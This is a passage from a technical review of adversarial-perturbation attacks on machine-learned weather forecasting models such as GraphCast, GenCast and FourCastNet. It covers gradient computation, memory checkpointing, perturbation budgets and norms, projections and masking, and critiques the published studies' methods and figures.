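Gradients can also become unstable for reasons other than forecast length. When Arif and colleagues restricted the perturbation to one variable in a four-step FourCastNet forecast, the gradients exploded and had to be clipped. In the heatwave search, Whittaker and Di Luca found that too large a step size produced big perturbations without any extra heat and sometimes made the simulation fail. They started the run eight days before the heatwave's peak, early enough for small changes to grow but late enough for the model to predict the event.

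### Memory and checkpointing

Each layer's Jacobian depends on the values that passed through the layer during the forecast. The backward pass uses these values in reverse order, so the simplest implementation stores them all, and memory use grows with each forecast step.

The weather states take up little of this memory. A 1° GraphCast state in single precision is about 22 megabytes, so 38 of them need less than one gigabyte. The network's internal values take up much more, because layer after layer produces them at tens of thousands of grid points and mesh nodes.

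Gradient checkpointing uses less memory but takes more time. During the forecast, the program keeps only some of the states and discards the internal values. During the backward pass, it reruns a short stretch of the forecast from the nearest stored state, uses the internal values from that stretch to compute the vector-Jacobian products, and then discards them.

The table compares four ways of handling a 16-step forecast. It assumes that the model takes one state as input and that its internal values for one step take 50 times as much memory as a state.

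| What the program keeps | Stored states | Steps whose internal values are in memory at once | Total memory, in states | Steps run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internal values | 0 | 16 | 800 | 0 |
| Every fourth state | 4 | 4 | 204 | 16 |
| Every state | 16 | 1 | 66 | 16 |
| Only the starting state | 1 | 1 | 51 | 136 |

Keeping every state cuts memory by more than 90% but means running each step one extra time. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forecast, the total time rises by a third. Keeping only the starting state saves little more memory and takes far more time, because the program has to rerun all 16 steps to go back through the last one, then 15 for the one before, and so on.

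Checkpointing matters most for models that take many short time steps, such as NeuralGCM with its conventional physics solver. Whittaker and Di Luca used checkpointing for their 11-day runs. With 2.8° grid spacing, the search fitted on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, but at 1.4°, with four times as many grid points, they needed a 40 GB card.

### What the searches cost

The published figures show that a single graphics card is enough for gradients through a long forecast on a coarse grid.

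| Search | Forecast length | Grid spacing | Graphics card | Computing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc-Attack on GraphCast's input | 9.5 days (38 steps) | 1° | 80 GB, with a peak use of 38.4 GiB | About 0.15 hours per target track |
| Matching GraphCast to real weather | Up to 32 days (128 steps) | 1° | 80 GB, which set the limit on length | About 4 hours per start time |
| Heatwave search with NeuralGCM | 11 days | 2.8° | 16 GB | 50 or 75 iterations |

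Computing the gradient through GraphCast is the most computationally demanding part of Cyc-Attack. When Deng and colleagues edited only the finished forecast, which doesn't require that gradient, each target took under two minutes on average and memory use peaked at 16.6 GiB.

Most Cyc-Attack runs must have stopped well short of the maximum number of iterations, because 0.15 hours, or nine minutes, is too short to complete them all. Deng and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 iterations in each of two optimisation phases. Completing all 2,000 in nine minutes would leave about 0.27 seconds for each 38-step forecast and its backward pass. Vonich and Hakim took four hours for 575 iterations, or about 27,000 six-hour steps, which is roughly half a second per step, forward and back. They used the same type of card, and double precision is slower, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. A tester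 who needs more iterations would need to allow more time.

Iteration counts can also understate how much computation a gradient search needs. Whittaker and Di Luca put the saving in computation at 33%, because 50 iterations produced a hotter forecast than any of 75 randomly varied runs. But each iteration includes a backward pass and, with checkpointing, a second run of the forecast. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forecast, 50 iterations take as long as 200 ordinary runs, so a fair comparison would give the random method 200 runs.

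Grid spacing limits these tests more than forecast length does. A 0.25° grid has about 16 times as many points as a 1° grid. If memory use rose in proportion, the Cyc-Attack search would need around 600 GiB without further checkpointing. Vonich and Hakim say they chose the 1° version of GraphCast because its memory needs are modest.

### GenCast's denoising steps

GenCast needs a different approach because each forecast step is a long calculation. To predict the weather 12 hours ahead, it fills an array with random noise and passes it repeatedly through a network called the denoiser. Each time, the denoiser takes the two previous weather states, the noisy array and the current noise level, and returns a less noisy array. GenCast then rescales the final result and adds it to the current state to get the next state.

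Price and colleagues use 20 rounds of denoising per forecast step. Each round calls the network twice, except the last, which calls it once, for a total of 39 calls. Imgrund and colleagues describe these as 40 steps. Every call takes the two weather states as input, so an exact gradient has to go back through all 39 calls. A two-day forecast has four forecast steps and therefore 156 sequential calls, more than the 128 in a 32-day GraphCast forecast.

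Checkpointing would reduce the memory this takes, but the program would still have to run every call. With 50 iterations per attack, the exact method needs 7,800 calls, each run forward and backward. Imgrund and colleagues consider this prohibitive, and they had 1,500 combinations of targets and settings to test. An exact gradient for a single case may well be feasible, given what others have done with GraphCast.

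GenCast's developers avoided the same long chain when they trained the model. They took a real change in the weather from the archive, added noise at a random level, and trained the denoiser to recover the change in a single call. They also trained it on single 12-hour steps rather than multi-step rollouts.

Another drawback of an exact gradient is that it would be exact for only one array of starting noise, and GenCast draws new noise for every forecast. The attacker needs a perturbation that works whatever the noise, so many rough gradients from different draws may be more useful than one exact gradient.

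### Two noise levels instead of forty steps

Earlier attacks on diffusion models used the same shortcut as training. They picked one noise level at random, filled an array with noise of that strength, and removed the noise in a single call to the denoiser. But the input's influence depends on the noise level. At a high level, the denoiser has to construct most of the forecast from the two weather states, so a perturbation to them can change the forecast a lot, while at a low level it makes only minor corrections. Using one random level per forecast step therefore makes the gradient vary widely from one iteration to the next.

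Imgrund and colleagues use two levels. For each 12-hour step, their method works as follows:

1. Draw one noise level, σ₀, from the noisier half of GenCast's schedule and another, σ₁, from the less noisy half.
2. Fill an array with random noise of level σ₀.
3. Call the denoiser once to bring the array from σ₀ down to σ₁, and once more to bring it from σ₁ to zero.
4. Use the result as the next weather state and go on to the next 12-hour step, with new levels and new noise.

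A two-day forecast now takes eight calls instead of 156, and every iteration includes both strong and weak influence from the input. The researchers chose 50 iterations so that the perturbation would remain effective despite the randomness of the forecasts.

They use the shortcut only to find the perturbation and score it on full GenCast forecasts, so a poor approximation can weaken the attack but can't exaggerate its measured success. They don't report how close the approximate gradient is to the exact one. A tester could measure this for a single 12-hour step, which takes only 39 calls, by averaging each gradient over the same set of noise draws and comparing the directions of the two averages.

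### The ablation and the two earlier attacks

To measure what each part of the method contributes, Imgrund and colleagues repeated the attack on 200 of the 1,500 combinations with parts removed. One part is the two-level approximation, and the other is a pair of improvements to the optimiser: momentum, which averages recent gradients, and a step size that falls during the search. The table shows how much of the full attack's effect on the forecast remained.

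| Version | Wind speed | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two noise levels, plain optimiser | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| One noise level, improved optimiser | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| One noise level, plain optimiser | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

For all three variables, the second noise level matters more than the improved optimiser. Removing this noise level reduces the attack's effect by about two-fifths on wind and two-thirds on rainfall.

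Rainfall may suffer most because its whole gradient has to pass through the denoiser, where the approximation applies. GenCast predicts each rainfall total from scratch and doesn't take rainfall as an input. It predicts wind and temperature as changes added to the previous state, so part of their gradient bypasses the denoiser. Imgrund and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They conclude that the interplay between the two parts is essential, but their figures suggest that each part helps by about the same proportion whether or not the other is present. If the parts worked independently, the share left after removing both would be the product of the shares left after removing each. For rainfall, that product is 54.4% of 33.9%, or 18.4%, which matches the measured value. For wind speed it is 53%, against a measured 56%, and for temperature it is 67%, against a measured 63%.

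The comparison also slightly favours the two-level version, because it calls the denoiser twice as often as the one-level version. If all versions ran for 50 iterations, the one-level attack used about half as much computing, and a stricter test would give it 100. The researchers didn't try three or more levels, so the table doesn't show whether two is best.

Imgrund and colleagues compared the two-level attack with two earlier attacks, AdvDM and DP-Attacker, which both rely on a single noise level. DP-Attacker's original task, attacking models that control robots, is closer to weather forecasting than AdvDM's because those models also produce a sequence of steps. As the budget grew, both earlier attacks fell further behind the two-level attack, most of all for rainfall.

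This agrees with the ablation, but the ablation is better evidence for the second noise level, because the earlier attacks were designed for other tasks and may differ in more than one respect. The comparison is more useful as a warning that an attack can fail even when the model is vulnerable. If the researchers had tried only AdvDM, which reached none of the thresholds for extreme weather, they might have concluded that GenCast was robust within the perturbation budget, but an attack with a better gradient succeeded within the same budget.

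## Limiting the size of the perturbation

A perturbation budget specifies how size is measured and the largest size allowed. The published attacks differ in both. Imgrund and colleagues report a budget of 0.25% noise, the cyclone attack allows changes of up to three standard deviations, and Arif and colleagues compare their perturbations with random noise. A reader has to convert these figures to the same units to tell which attack changed the starting weather least.

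### Three measures of size

Write dᵢ for the change to input value i in standardised units, and D for the number of input values. Three norms are in common use:

maximum norm: the largest |dᵢ|

Euclidean norm: √(Σ dᵢ²)

mean-absolute norm: (1/D) Σ |dᵢ|

The Euclidean norm grows with the number of values, D, so a tester comparing grids of different sizes should divide it by √D, which gives the root mean square (RMS) change. A plain sum of absolute changes also grows with D. In FABLE, Deng and colleagues use such a sum to measure how close the altered input is to the original. An average absolute change of 0.01 gives a sum of about 246 for the 24,576 input values of their small FourCastNet, but about 109,000 for GenCast's two input states.

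The invented perturbations below, each to one GenCast state of 5.47 million values, show how far the measures can disagree.

| Perturbation | Maximum | RMS | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | about 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 1 at one value in a hundred | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 at a single value | 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0000005 |

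The choice of norm also affects the pattern of the perturbation. Suppose an attack loss has the gradient (4, −3, 0) with respect to three inputs. For small changes, the best perturbation under each budget is:

| Budget | Best perturbation | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No value changes by more than 1 | (−1, 1, 0) | 7 |
| Euclidean norm of at most 1 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 5 |
| Absolute changes add up to at most 1 | (−1, 0, 0) | 4 |

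A limit on the largest change favours changing every value that has any influence by the full amount allowed. A limit on the Euclidean norm favours changes in proportion to the gradient. A limit on the mean absolute change favours changing only the most influential value, which would appear on a weather map as a spike at one grid point.

### Which standard deviation

The size of a standardised unit depends on which standard deviation the tester divides by. The standard deviation of two-metre temperature in the FABLE data is 21.05 K, which includes the differences between the tropics and Antarctica and between January and July. The typical error of a 12-hour temperature forecast is on the order of 1 K. "Three standard deviations" could therefore mean 63 K or about 3 K.

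A single Euclidean limit on the whole state also lets the optimiser put the entire perturbation into one variable. If the limit is an RMS change of 0.1 over GenCast's 84 variables, one variable alone can have an RMS change of 0.1 × √84, or about 0.92. Separate limits for each variable prevent this. The tester should then say whether temperature at 13 pressure levels counts as one variable or as 13, because typical errors differ between levels.

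A perturbation of the same size is easier to notice in some places than in others, so a tester can also set a separate limit for each grid point, based on how large forecast errors usually are there.

### Area weighting

The crowding of grid points near the poles distorts the measured size of a perturbation as well as the attack loss. The area-weighted RMS corrects for this:

√(Σ aᵢdᵢ² / Σ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is again the area of the grid cell, which shrinks roughly in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. Without the weights, a warm patch at 60° N covers twice as many grid points as a patch of the same size and strength at the equator, so its sum of squares is twice as large and its RMS is 1.4 times as large.

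This may help explain why Imgrund and colleagues needed larger perturbations for sites further from the equator. They suggest replacing the grid with an evenly spaced mesh, like the one GenCast already uses internally. But their formula for the size of a perturbation has no area weights, so some of the trend may come from how they measure size and not from the model. Recalculating the sizes with area weights would show how much of the trend comes from the measurement.

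Averages also need to be weighted by area. Suppose a perturbation cools every grid point poleward of 45° by 0.1 units and warms all the others by 0.1. Each group contains about half of the points, so the unweighted average is close to zero, but the area-weighted average is a warming of 0.04 units.

A limit on the maximum norm needs no area weights because it applies to each value separately. The optimiser still has more values to adjust per square kilometre near the poles.

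### Projections

For each kind of budget, the projection gives the nearest perturbation within that budget. The table shows the result for a perturbation with three changes of 6, −3 and 2.

| Budget | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No change larger than 3 | Clip each value | 3, −3, 2 |
| Euclidean norm of at most 3.5 | Multiply all values by 3.5/7 | 3, −1.5, 1 |
| Absolute changes add up to at most 5 | Move each value 2 closer to zero, stopping at zero | 4, −1, 0 |

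Clipping changes only the values that exceed the limit, while rescaling shrinks every value by the same factor and so preserves the perturbation's pattern. Rescaling can also enforce an area-weighted RMS limit, with the perturbation's size computed using area weights.

The projection for a mean-absolute budget removes small changes altogether:

dᵢ → sign(dᵢ) · max(|dᵢ| − θ, 0)

The program picks the number θ so that the result just meets the budget. In the example, θ is 2.

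A tester can limit both the mean absolute change and the change to each value, which prevents the attack from concentrating the whole perturbation in one large spike. Shirian and Vadaei (2026) do this for image classifiers in *Don't Waste the Noise*. With pixel values from 0 to 1, they limit the average absolute change to 4/255, while the limit for a single pixel varies around 12/255. About a third of the image can therefore change by the full per-pixel limit.

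The program clips changes to the pixel limits, then to the valid range of pixel values, and applies the mean-absolute projection last. The order matters because the projection only moves changes closer to zero, so it can't break the limits already enforced. With a limit of 3 per value and a total absolute change of 5, the changes 6, −3 and 2 first become 3, −3 and 2, and then 2, −2 and 1. This result satisfies both limits, but the nearest one that does is 3, −1.5 and 0.5. A weather tester could use the same sequence, replacing the pixel range with a check that humidity stays above zero.

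Shirian and Vadaei also show that an attack's strength doesn't depend only on the limits on the perturbation's size. They added a term to the loss that rewards changes in the parts of the image where the unperturbed gradient is large. With the same limits, their attack succeeded 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points more often than the best of three comparable attacks. A failed attack may therefore have perturbed the wrong places.

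### The GenCast budget

Imgrund and colleagues limit the standard deviation of the perturbation over the globe, separately for each variable, and require its average to be zero. For variable v, with average μᵥ and standard deviation σᵥ over all grid points, the projection is:

δ → (δ − μᵥ) · min(ε, σᵥ) / σᵥ

If ε is 0.1 and the changes at four grid points are 0.5, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.1, the program first subtracts their average, 0.2, which leaves 0.3, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. The standard deviation of these values is 0.3, three times ε, so the program divides them by three and returns 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1.

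When the average change is zero, the standard deviation equals the RMS change, so this budget limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation to each variable. It sets no separate limit on the change at any single point. If the optimiser concentrates the perturbation on k of the 65,160 grid points, the change there can reach about ε√(65,160/k), which is about 255ε at one point or 25ε across a region of 100 points. A zero average also allows regional biases, because warming over one ocean can offset cooling over another. Imgrund and colleagues don't report the largest change their attacks made at any point.

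One study bases ε, the limit on the perturbation's size, on the influence of a single satellite. About 100 weather satellites contribute to ECMWF's analysis, so on average each accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. The study uses background error, the error of the short forecast that goes into the analysis, as a cautious substitute because it is usually smaller than observation error. It limits the increase in noise to 0.25% of the background error.

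The background error estimate for each variable is the mean squared difference between GenCast's single-step, 12-hour forecasts and the ERA5 analyses for the same times, taken over all grid points and all forecasts in the test year. This is only a proxy for the background error of ECMWF's own system. Each forecast is a single GenCast run, and its random variation makes the differences larger than they would be for an average of many runs. Each variable also has just one value for the whole globe, so the limit is loose where forecasts are usually accurate and strict where they aren't.

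The 1% figure is an assumption about an average satellite. Satellites carry different instruments and influence different variables, and a share of the total error isn't the same as a share of control over the analysis. The derivation supports the budget as a plausible order of magnitude, but it doesn't measure how much one satellite could change the analysis.

### What "0.25% noise" means

The paper's wording leaves open how ε relates to the percentage. Let σ be the standard deviation of the background error. Independent errors add as variances, so a perturbation with standard deviation ε raises the total variance from σ² to σ² + ε². The 0.25% could describe ε itself, the rise in variance, or the rise in the total standard deviation:

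ε = 0.0025σ

ε = √0.0025 · σ = 0.05σ

ε = √(1.0025² − 1) · σ ≈ 0.071σ

Imgrund and colleagues don't give σ in kelvin, so the table uses an assumed round value of 1 K for two-metre temperature. Its kelvin figures scale with that value.

| What rises by, or equals, 0.25% | ε | ε for σ = 1 K | Rise in total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε as a share of σ | 0.0025σ | 0.0025 K | 0.0006% |
| Total variance | 0.05σ | 0.05 K | 0.25% |
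| Total standard deviation | 0.071σ | 0.07 K | 0.50% |

The sentence that sets the limit refers to "0.25 % of the standard deviation of the background error", which, read literally, means ε = 0.0025σ. However, the axes of the paper's graphs are labelled as increases in noise. Elsewhere the paper compares ε, a standard deviation, with a variance, so its wording is not enough to determine which limit was intended.

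Imgrund and colleagues calculate how often a chi-square test, which compares the variance of a sample with a known value, would detect the added noise. The sample variance of n independent values fluctuates by chance by a fraction √(2/n), which is 0.06% for 5.47 million values. A perturbation of 0.0025σ raises the variance by a hundredth of this amount. The test would then flag perturbed states no more often than unperturbed ones, and the rate would be the same for every attack.

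The reported rates range from 0.20% for rainfall and 3.07% for wind with the paper's own attack to 45.85% for temperature with DP-Attacker. On average, DP-Attacker reached the threshold for extreme heat within the 0.25% limit. Differences this large require the variance to rise by about 0.06% or more, as it does with ε = 0.05σ or 0.071σ. The percentage therefore almost certainly describes a rise in the total noise, and the largest perturbations were 20 to 28 times as large as the literal wording implies.

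The test results don't show which of the two remaining values is correct, partly because the paper doesn't give the test's false-alarm rate. Reading the 0.25% as a rise in variance fits the derivation slightly better, because it is then a quarter of one satellite's 1% share. The published code should show which value is correct, and anyone repeating the experiment should print ε and σ for each variable in physical units before starting.

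Under either definition the perturbations are small. At the 0.25% limit, an RMS change of 0.05 to 0.07 K made the forecast at the target 24.6 °C too warm on average. The 0.08% perturbation that was enough on average to produce a forecast of extreme heat corresponds to an RMS change of about 0.03 to 0.04 K. But if the optimiser concentrated the whole allowed temperature change in 100 neighbouring points, the change there could reach 1.3 to 1.8 K at the 0.25% limit.

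The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. This percentage refers to the strength of the added noise. It can't refer to the number of values changed, because nothing in the projection keeps values at zero, and subtracting the average alters nearly every grid point.

### The cyclone attack's budget

In Cyc-Attack, Deng and colleagues clip every input change at three standard deviations, measured from the normal variation of the weather rather than from forecast error. This limit would be 63 K for two-metre temperature in the FABLE data, although the attack does not change that variable.

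Deng and colleagues limit edits to a finished forecast to ten standard deviations. They explain that a perturbation must be strong enough to keep influencing the tracker over 38 steps. This reasoning fits a change to the input, whose effect must last through the rollout, better than an edit to the forecast, which can change every step directly.

Limits this wide are a poor guide to the size of the perturbation the search finds. In the forecast edits for the ten major storms, the average absolute change was 0.0003 for the full method and 0.2169 without its distance weights, although the clipping limit was the same. For changes to GraphCast's input, the averages were 0.0502 for Cyc-Attack and 0.4337 for ALA, the attack it was compared with. If these averages are in standardised units, as seems likely, Cyc-Attack's typical input change was about a sixtieth of what the limit allowed.

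The largest changes matter too, and for these Deng and colleagues compare the range of the altered inputs with the range in their data for 285 cyclones. Wind and sea-level pressure stayed inside it. Geopotential didn't:

| Pressure level | Highest value in the cyclone data | Highest value in the altered inputs | Difference in height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hPa | 96,788 m²/s² | 104,380 m²/s² | 774 m |
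| 500 hPa | 59,110 m²/s² | 63,339 m²/s² | 431 m |

Deng and colleagues say that the altered geopotential values slightly exceed the range in their data, but the excess is equivalent to 431 m of height (geopotential divided by the acceleration of gravity). This puts the 500 hPa level at about 6,460 m, compared with a maximum of about 6,030 m in their data. They expect a lower clipping limit to fix this, but they don't report how many storms the attack could still move with one.

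The range check is also weak, because it uses one range for the whole globe. A sea-level pressure that is normal in a Siberian winter would pass even if the optimiser put it over the Caribbean.

### WAAPO's penalty on extreme values

WAAPO, the FourCastNet attack, has no budget for δ. Arif and colleagues instead add a penalty to the attack loss:

Σₜ Σₙ 0.01 · max(0, ‖Zₜ,ₙ‖∞ − εₙ)

Zₜ,ₙ is the field of variable n at step t of the perturbed forecast, including the starting state, and ‖Zₜ,ₙ‖∞ is the field's largest absolute value. The limit εₙ is meant to be the largest value the variable reaches in a five-day forecast. A second penalty, on total variation, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring points.

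This εₙ limits the values in the perturbed weather state rather than the size of the perturbation. The optimiser can turn a cool region into a hot one without penalty as long as no point exceeds the global extreme. Taking the absolute value loosens the limit further, because a cold extreme can also set the limit for warm values. With the FABLE mean of 278.27 K and standard deviation of 21.05 K, a polar temperature of −60 °C is 3.1 standard deviations below the mean. A limit of 3.1 standard deviations in both directions would allow temperatures up to 70 °C.

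The published settings are also doubtful. All but one of the 20 listed values of εₙ lie between 0.00000006 and 0.000005, far too small for the largest value of any weather field, standardised or not. If the program used these values, the penalty would apply to every variable at every step.

The penalty would hardly affect the search. If the largest standardised value in each field is about 5, the penalty adds up to about 4 over 20 variables and four steps. The main term of the loss is a sum of squared differences over 20.8 million values, so an average squared difference of only 0.01 makes it about 208,000. The penalty would matter only if the program averaged the squared differences instead of adding them, so a tester who reuses the method should print both terms.

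### WAAPO and random noise

Arif and colleagues do report the size of their perturbations after the search, as a ratio to random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every variable:

‖δ‖ / (0.3 · √(LMN))

L and M are the numbers of grid points in longitude and latitude, and N is the number of variables (20). The ratio is 0.565 for the attack that changes only two-metre temperature. The paper concludes that the perturbation is smaller than the noise.

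That is true of the whole state, but the noise is spread over 20 variables and the perturbation is all in one. The RMS change to that variable follows from the reported ratio:

0.565 × 0.3 × √20 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations

Arif and colleagues don't give this figure, which is two and a half times the 0.3 that the noise adds to the same variable. That variable has a standard deviation of 21.05 K, so the figure corresponds to an RMS change of about 16 K in the starting temperature, compared with 6.3 K for the noise.

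The attack confined to South America has a ratio of 0.105, which looks smaller still. Its mask covers 200 by 300 grid points, or 60,000 of 1,038,240. If it changes only temperature, as the description suggests, the RMS change inside the mask is:

0.105 × 0.3 × √(20 × 1,038,240 / 60,000) ≈ 0.59 standard deviations

The temperature change is about 12 K. Much of the region is tropical, where temperatures vary far less than the global standard deviation, so most of the change would be obvious on a map. A fair comparison with random noise would confine the noise to the same variable and region.

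### Which results can be compared

The last column of the table compares the three attacks on a single scale, two-metre temperature, assuming a background error of 1 K and a normal standard deviation of 21.05 K.

| Study | Limit on the perturbation | Reported or implied size | Equivalent in two-metre temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | Standard deviation over the globe, for each variable | RMS of up to 0.05 to 0.07 background-error standard deviations | 0.05 to 0.07 K |
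| Deng and colleagues, Cyc-Attack | Three standard deviations at any point | Mean absolute change of 0.05 standard deviations | 1.1 K |
| Arif and colleagues, temperature only | None on δ | RMS of 0.76 standard deviations | 16 K |

The rows still use different norms, and the cyclone attack's figure is only a conversion because that attack doesn't change this variable. But the GenCast and FourCastNet attacks differ by a factor of more than 200, which is far too much for these details to explain.

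Comparisons within a study are more reliable when the attacks share a budget. Cyc-Attack and ALA, for example, had the same clipping limit, and Cyc-Attack matched more tracks with an average change about one-ninth the size of ALA's. The two WAAPO ratios, in contrast, are little help in judging which perturbation was stronger where it was applied, because one covers the globe and the other a patch.

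These results don't rank the weather models by robustness. GenCast's forecast changed after the smallest perturbation, but the attack on it also had a different goal and lead time. The FourCastNet result is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model, since a forecast should change when its initial state is off by 16 K. To compare models, a tester would have to attack each one with the same target and, for each variable, the same area-weighted RMS limit in physical units, and also report the largest change at any point.

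## Restricting the perturbation by variable, region and scale

A budget limits the size of a perturbation but not which variables or regions it changes. The attack on GenCast can adjust every input variable all over the globe to change the wind over one city. A tester may want to know whether a narrower perturbation would be enough, such as one that changes a single variable over one continent.

### Masks as projections

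The projection for a mask m multiplies it by the perturbation, value by value, so that only the changes where m is 1 remain:

δ → m · δ

Removing the forbidden changes and leaving the others alone gives the nearest perturbation that respects the mask. In WAAPO, the attack on FourCastNet, Arif and colleagues do this after every step. They use a list of permitted variables and a map of permitted grid points, so a value can change only if its variable and grid point are both permitted.

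A tester can apply a mask and a clipping limit in either order. The GenCast budget is harder to combine with a mask because its projection subtracts the perturbation's average from every grid point. If the mask comes first, the subtraction puts a small change back at all the points the mask had cleared. The tester can avoid this by computing the average over the permitted points and subtracting it only there.

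The cyclone attack by Deng and colleagues also uses a variable mask, which allows changes to 15 of the 83 fields in each GraphCast input state: sea-level pressure, the two wind components near the ground and at four pressure levels, and temperature and geopotential at 300 and 500 hPa.

An attack can also use gradients to select the mask. STPGD, a method from traffic forecasting, scores each location by its gradient and runs PGD on the highest-scoring ones. In FABLE, Deng and colleagues allowed STPGD to change 1,536 of the 2,048 points on their global temperature grid. It left a total error of 6.09 standardised units in the target region, compared with 0.69 for PGD on all points. The scoring may explain the larger error, because it counts only positive gradients. A location where the gradient is negative at every time step scores zero, although changing it in the other direction would work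 just as well.

### Placing the mask upstream

The mask sets the region where the input may change, and the attack loss sets the region whose forecast is targeted. These regions need not overlap, and for a forecast several days ahead they often shouldn't, because the effects of a perturbation move with the weather.

When Hakim and Masanam tested Pangu-Weather, they expected that a local change could affect the whole globe in one step, since nothing in the model's training prevents this. They placed a trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific in otherwise average winter weather. After two days it had only reached the central Pacific. By day four it had spread into a chain of highs and lows whose leading edge lay along western North America, about 7,000 km from where the trough started, which is a speed of some 1,800 km a day. In another experiment, signals moved along the equator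 in both directions at nearly the same speed, around 20 m/s.

To change a two-day forecast for western Europe, a tester would place the mask over the Atlantic, up to about 3,500 km to the west. The leading edge of the disturbance moves faster than the trough, so tracing a weather system back to its starting point can underestimate this distance.

FourCastNet might behave differently, because its layers use Fourier transforms that combine values from the whole globe at every step. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on a successor, SFNO. It compares six-hour forecasts made with and without one pressure observation in the North Pacific. Around the observation, the effect had a similar horizontal pattern in SFNO, GraphCast and a conventional model, but it was much stronger and reached much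 higher into the atmosphere in both learned models. A mask that permits only surface changes may therefore restrict an attack less than it seems to.

A gradient map is a better guide to which region to perturb than a rule about distance. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) computes one for Cyclone Xynthia, which hit western Europe in February 2010. The target was the kinetic energy of the wind in a box over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead. The learned model's map had structures very similar to those in a map from a conventional model's adjoint. CW3E (2025), the research centre that led the study, also shows maps for 24 and 48 hours.

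The sensitivity map also depends on the quantity in the loss. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* cites a study of a badly forecast US East Coast snowstorm that computed separate sensitivities for forecast error, low-level rotation, the sharpening of fronts and vertical motion. A mask chosen for one of these quantities may work poorly for another.

Before running a masked attack, the tester can calculate how much of the gradient the mask keeps:

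Σ |gᵢ| over permitted values / Σ |gᵢ| over all values

If each value may change by up to the same amount, the share of the gradient's L1 norm inside the mask equals the share of the unmasked attack's effect that remains under the linear approximation. A mask that covers 6% of the values and keeps 60% of the gradient is well placed. If it keeps only 1%, a failed attack is better evidence of a poorly placed mask than of a robust model.

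### WAAPO with one variable and one region

Arif and colleagues tested two masks on a 24-hour FourCastNet forecast. The target was the state 120 hours after the start, as in their unrestricted attack.

In one test, the attack could change only two-metre temperature in the input. The resulting temperature map looked much like the one from the unrestricted attack. Arif and colleagues conclude that the attack shifted temperature while leaving correlated variables, such as surface pressure and ten-metre wind, unchanged. The mask guarantees that those variables are unchanged in the input, but not in the forecast, because FourCastNet uses all 20 variables to predict all 20 at each step. The attack loss also covers all 20, so the search favoured changes in the wind and pressure forecasts too. The published forecast maps show only temperature, so they can't confirm that the other variables stayed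 the same.

Some of the effect may be the initial perturbation persisting. The paper's noise ratio implies an RMS change of about 16 K to the starting temperature, and part of a change that large could last a day. A tester can check this by comparing a map of δ with a map of the difference between the target and the ordinary forecast. If they look alike, the optimiser has mostly added that difference to the starting state.

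The other test confined the changes to a patch of 200 by 300 grid points over South America. Its published coordinates are 85° W to 35° W and 15° N to 60° S. The patch covers nearly 8% of the Earth's surface, more than twice the continent's area. The forecast changed within the patch and, according to Arif and colleagues, nowhere else. But the temperatures didn't match the target, and the researchers don't say how large the mismatch was.

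They suggest that spatial mixing in the model dilutes a local perturbation over time. At 20 m/s, influence travels about 1,700 km in a day, while the patch is about 5,500 km wide at the equator. Mixing could therefore weaken the perturbation near the edges but should leave much of the centre unaffected. It would also carry some of the change out of the patch, which is hard to reconcile with the difference staying inside it.

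The loss may be a better explanation. It compares the whole global state with the target, and temperature in the patch accounts for only 0.3% of the values. The optimiser can therefore lower the loss by bringing wind or pressure closer to the target while temperature moves further from it. To separate the two explanations, a tester could restrict the loss to temperature inside the patch and repeat the attack for forecasts of 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours. If mixing is the cause, the mismatch should begin at the edges of the patch and spread inwards as the lead time grows.

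### The physical objection

In the real atmosphere, temperature, pressure and wind constrain each other. Pressure levels, for example, are higher above warm air. Outside the tropics, large-scale wind blows nearly parallel to the height contours of a pressure level, at a speed close to:

wind speed = (g / f) × slope of the pressure level

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. At 45°, a pressure level that slopes 100 m over 1,000 km corresponds to a wind of about 9.5 m/s. An attack that tilts the pressure level without changing the wind breaks this relation, which is called geostrophic balance.

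WAAPO's temperature attack causes a different conflict, because it changes only the air near the ground. Temperature typically falls by about 10 K between the surface and the 850 hPa level, some 1.5 km up. The RMS change in the South American patch was about 12 K. Where the attack warms the surface by that much, the drop becomes about 22 K, well above the roughly 15 K at which real air would start to overturn. FourCastNet also receives the 850 hPa temperature, so its input contains this conflict.

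An inconsistent input doesn't necessarily make an attack fail. Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500 hPa level by 100 m over one region in Pangu-Weather's input and left every other variable alone. The model created the missing wind itself:

| Time | Deepest point of the low | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 m | No change from average |
| 1 hour | −89 m | About 5 m/s, blowing into the low |
| 3 hours | −74 m | About 10 m/s, turning clockwise |
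| 6 hours | −58 m | Nearly parallel to the height contours |

The real atmosphere adjusts in a similar way. The single-variable change lost 42% of its depth in six hours, but the rest remained, and the wind had changed to match it. A comparable attack would need a larger initial change and would alter the forecasts of other variables.

Learned models behaved much worse when Slivinski and colleagues used them in an assimilation system and corrected the state every six hours with real pressure observations. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and SFNO all accumulated grid-scale noise and became unstable within four weeks. The link between surface pressure and the height of the 500 hPa level also weakened. The two experiments are compatible, since one used a single smooth disturbance and the other added many small, successive corrections. Learned models may handle broad imbalances well but fine-grained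 ones badly.

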